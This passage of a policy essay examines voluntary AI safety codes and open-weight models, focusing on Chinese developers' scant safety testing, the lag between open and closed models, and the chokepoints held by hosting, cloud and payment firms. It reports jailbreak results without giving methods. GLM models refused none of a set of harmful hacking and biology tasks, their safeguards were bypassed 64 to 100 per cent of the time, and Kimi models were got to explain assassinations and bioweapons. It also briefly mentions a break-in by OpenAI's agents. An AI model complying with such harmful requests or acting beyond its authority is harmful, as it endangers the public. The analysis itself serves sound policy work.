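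China also has a voluntary AI code aimed at consumer brands. In December 2025 eight platforms, including the shopping site JD.com and the video app Douyin, signed a pledge with Beijing's consumer association, according to MLex's *Chinese platforms sign first responsible-AI pledge after probe flags oversight gaps* (2025). The association had spent three months investigating problems such as undisclosed AI-generated presenters and misleading marketing. Famous brands do seem to attract this kind of code, but it covers what shoppers see, not whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

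### Whether they publish safety tests

Chinese developers publish few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine of them released between 2021 and September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, only 31 had a published result for that specific model, and only nine had one by release day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 of the models.

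These figures do not show how much testing took place, because companies may test in private. The count of 857 releases from nine developers must also include many minor versions, which few companies anywhere would test separately. SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for American companies and did not separate open models from closed ones. A more telling finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published safety reports for some of their major models.

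Safety frameworks are also scarce. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which used evidence up to 8 November 2025, found that even the strongest companies lacked adequate safeguards and independent oversight. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud had no public framework. All three received grades in the D range, and Alibaba, which has the biggest consumer brand of the three, scored lowest with a D-minus. The index did credit Chinese firms with a stronger baseline on some measures because the law requires them to label AI-generated content and report incidents.

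Zhipu missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework and still had none nine months later. It had published no limit on risk, so nobody could accuse it of releasing a model that exceeded one.

Zhipu's models have since become much more capable. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, a set of offensive hacking and biology tasks that could be used for harm, and the model refused none of them. Anthropic tested its successor, GLM-5.3, in September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has a reason to publicise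 such results, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of recent open models.

Some Chinese AI testing is not public. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes official tests in July 2025 of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. The testers put only four in the two lowest risk categories and nine in the medium one. Most of the results they have reported over the years do not name the model, so a customer who wanted to avoid the riskiest models could not have identified them. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* adds that Chinese rules require companies to report serious security incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Zhipu published a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, but later removed it and said that future findings would go through state databases.

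This evidence is mostly about Chinese companies, so it cannot separate the effect of publishing weights from that of working under Chinese law. Mistral, which is French, also missed the Seoul deadline, which is limited evidence that Chinese law is not the full explanation.

### How far behind open models are

It would matter less that open-weight developers stay outside the codes if their models were years behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open model's score on a set of general tests and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

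The gap depends on the date and the kind of test as well as the models. It was only 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open model appears. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), from the research group Epoch AI, reports a wider gap in cybersecurity than Raschka found in general ability.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
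|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Tom's Hardware, citing Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 3 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

These estimates may be too short. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. This may be because developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material resembling the public questions. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

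### Leakage from closed models to open ones

Even if every branded company kept a promise not to help people break into computer systems, a criminal could, by these estimates, wait about half a year and download an open model with the same ability. A code that binds only branded firms would therefore delay the harm and move it elsewhere. In one respect this is worse than leakage in the soy trade, because any number of people can use a published model indefinitely, while buyers of rejected soy need a new harvest each year.

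The delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to find and fix weaknesses. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone five months later. But finding a weakness protects users only once they install the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

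In at least one documented case, a defender switched to an open model because closed ones were too restricted. While investigating the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face found American models with tighter limits less useful, so it used GLM-5.2, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Attackers have the same reason to switch, but they seldom disclose which model they use, so nobody knows how many have switched.

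Leakage also weakens the case for restraint among companies that have signed. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) describes how GLM-5.2 came out while the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release its latest models. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that it was no longer possible to keep such abilities from malicious users. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 the next month, Trump's adviser David Sacks used it to argue against slowing American developers with too much regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. This goes further than the evidence supports, because a lag of several months on every new ability gives defenders a head start each time, which they would lose if closed developers stopped holding anything back.

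How much of the AI market the codes cover is hard to estimate because the figures vary widely. Chinese labs supplied about three-quarters of the text processed through OpenRouter in late November 2026, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. But American models had 81 per cent of app downloads in the third quarter. Consumer pressure therefore reaches most people who chat with an AI on their phones, and much less of the work that programmers send to models directly.

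### What open release offers in return

Defenders of open release can reply that it makes a developer easier to check. SaferAI, AISI, Anthropic and the American government's AI testing centre could all test Zhipu's models without its permission, and the centre published an assessment of GLM-5.3 in September. By contrast, Apollo and METR can study OpenAI's unreleased models only on OpenAI's terms. AISI also notes that some safety research is impossible without the weights.

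Open release therefore raises *p* in the inequality but does little to raise *L*, because most users pay the developer nothing and the developer cannot repair the copies they already have. Outsiders can learn from the weights what the finished model does, but not which safety tests the developer ran or whether it cut them short to meet a launch date.

The other reply is that open models help people whom companies would not bother to serve. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language and East African farmers diagnosing diseased cassava on a phone with no signal. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but AISI lists similar advantages: users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their needs and rely on it remaining available, because nobody can recall it.

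The codes may also suit large companies better than small ones. AI Central, a newsletter, argues that the White House accord describes safety teams, auditors and board committees that the biggest developers already have. If Congress turned the accord into law, open-weight developers would have to build these from scratch. This is a fair objection to the form of the accord, but less so to asking for a safety test before release, because a developer cannot usefully run one afterwards.

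### Programmers and business customers

Companies still want programmers to admire and use the models they give away. The Meta researcher Ravid Shwartz Ziv, quoted in Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*, thinks firms such as Nvidia and Microsoft publish weights mostly to gain publicity and get people to try their technology. A bad reputation among programmers could therefore hurt a developer that shoppers have never heard of.

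Programmers seem to care more about ability and price than safety. GLM-5.2, which had refused none of SaferAI's harmful tasks, won praise in Silicon Valley for matching one of Anthropic's strongest models. Criticism can still have some effect. Moonshot began a review after researchers got its Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. The review may improve the next model, but it cannot change copies people have already downloaded.

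Business customers are better placed to insist on conditions. Several people told Understanding AI that their organisations could not use Qwen or other Chinese models for branding or compliance reasons. This resembles a clothing brand avoiding a risky factory, but the objection was apparently to where the models came from, so a developer cannot answer it by publishing a safety test. A business that runs an open model can also add its own filters, which gives it less reason to demand better ones from the developer.

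### Hosting sites and cloud firms

Most open models reach users through Hugging Face, which could refuse to host models without safety information. It has long encouraged developers to attach a "model card" describing what a model does and where it fails. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang and colleagues examined about 75,000 models on the site and found that fewer than half had a card. The models with cards accounted for roughly 90 per cent of downloads.

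Popular models are thus much better documented than obscure ones, which fits the idea that developers care about their reputation with users. But documentation may also make models more popular, since people prefer to download a model that comes with instructions. A model with a card has not necessarily been tested for safety, either. Developers filled in the training section most often, and the sections they most often left empty included those on limitations and evaluation.

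Cloud firms have a different kind of power over the largest models. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested set-up for running it needs at least 64 specialised chips, so few people who download it can use it without renting computers. A small number of cloud companies could therefore act as the soy traders did and refuse to run any model that lacked a safety framework.

Cloud companies have little reason to restrict open-weight models, because they earn money from every model they run, including free ones that many customers want. Any control they have over a particular AI ability also fades quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

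### Payment firms, app stores and nudification apps

Payment firms have forced Civitai, a site where users publish image models, to change its rules. Many of these models are altered versions of open-weight ones. In May 2025 Civitai's card processor dropped it over explicit AI-generated content. Civitai kept most of that content but banned models and images depicting real people, saying new payment partners required the ban.

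The ban succeeded after years of complaints had failed, and it did not depend on users objecting. That matters because, as with Grok, the people in the pictures were not the customers. But the ban covered only one site. In July the news outlet 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 models of real people, many of which users had moved there from Civitai. People who had already downloaded a model could also keep using it.

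App stores can remove an app that makes such images, regardless of who built its model, but they don't control websites or software installed on home computers. Payment firms can't stop a free tool either, because it has no payments to block.

The European Union has legislated against some of what voluntary codes leave uncovered. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, and AI-generated sexual images of children. The ban applies whether or not an app has a brand or takes card payments, and whether or not its developer has signed a code. It is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect, and it will be hard to enforce against an anonymous developer outside Europe or a person running a modified model at home.
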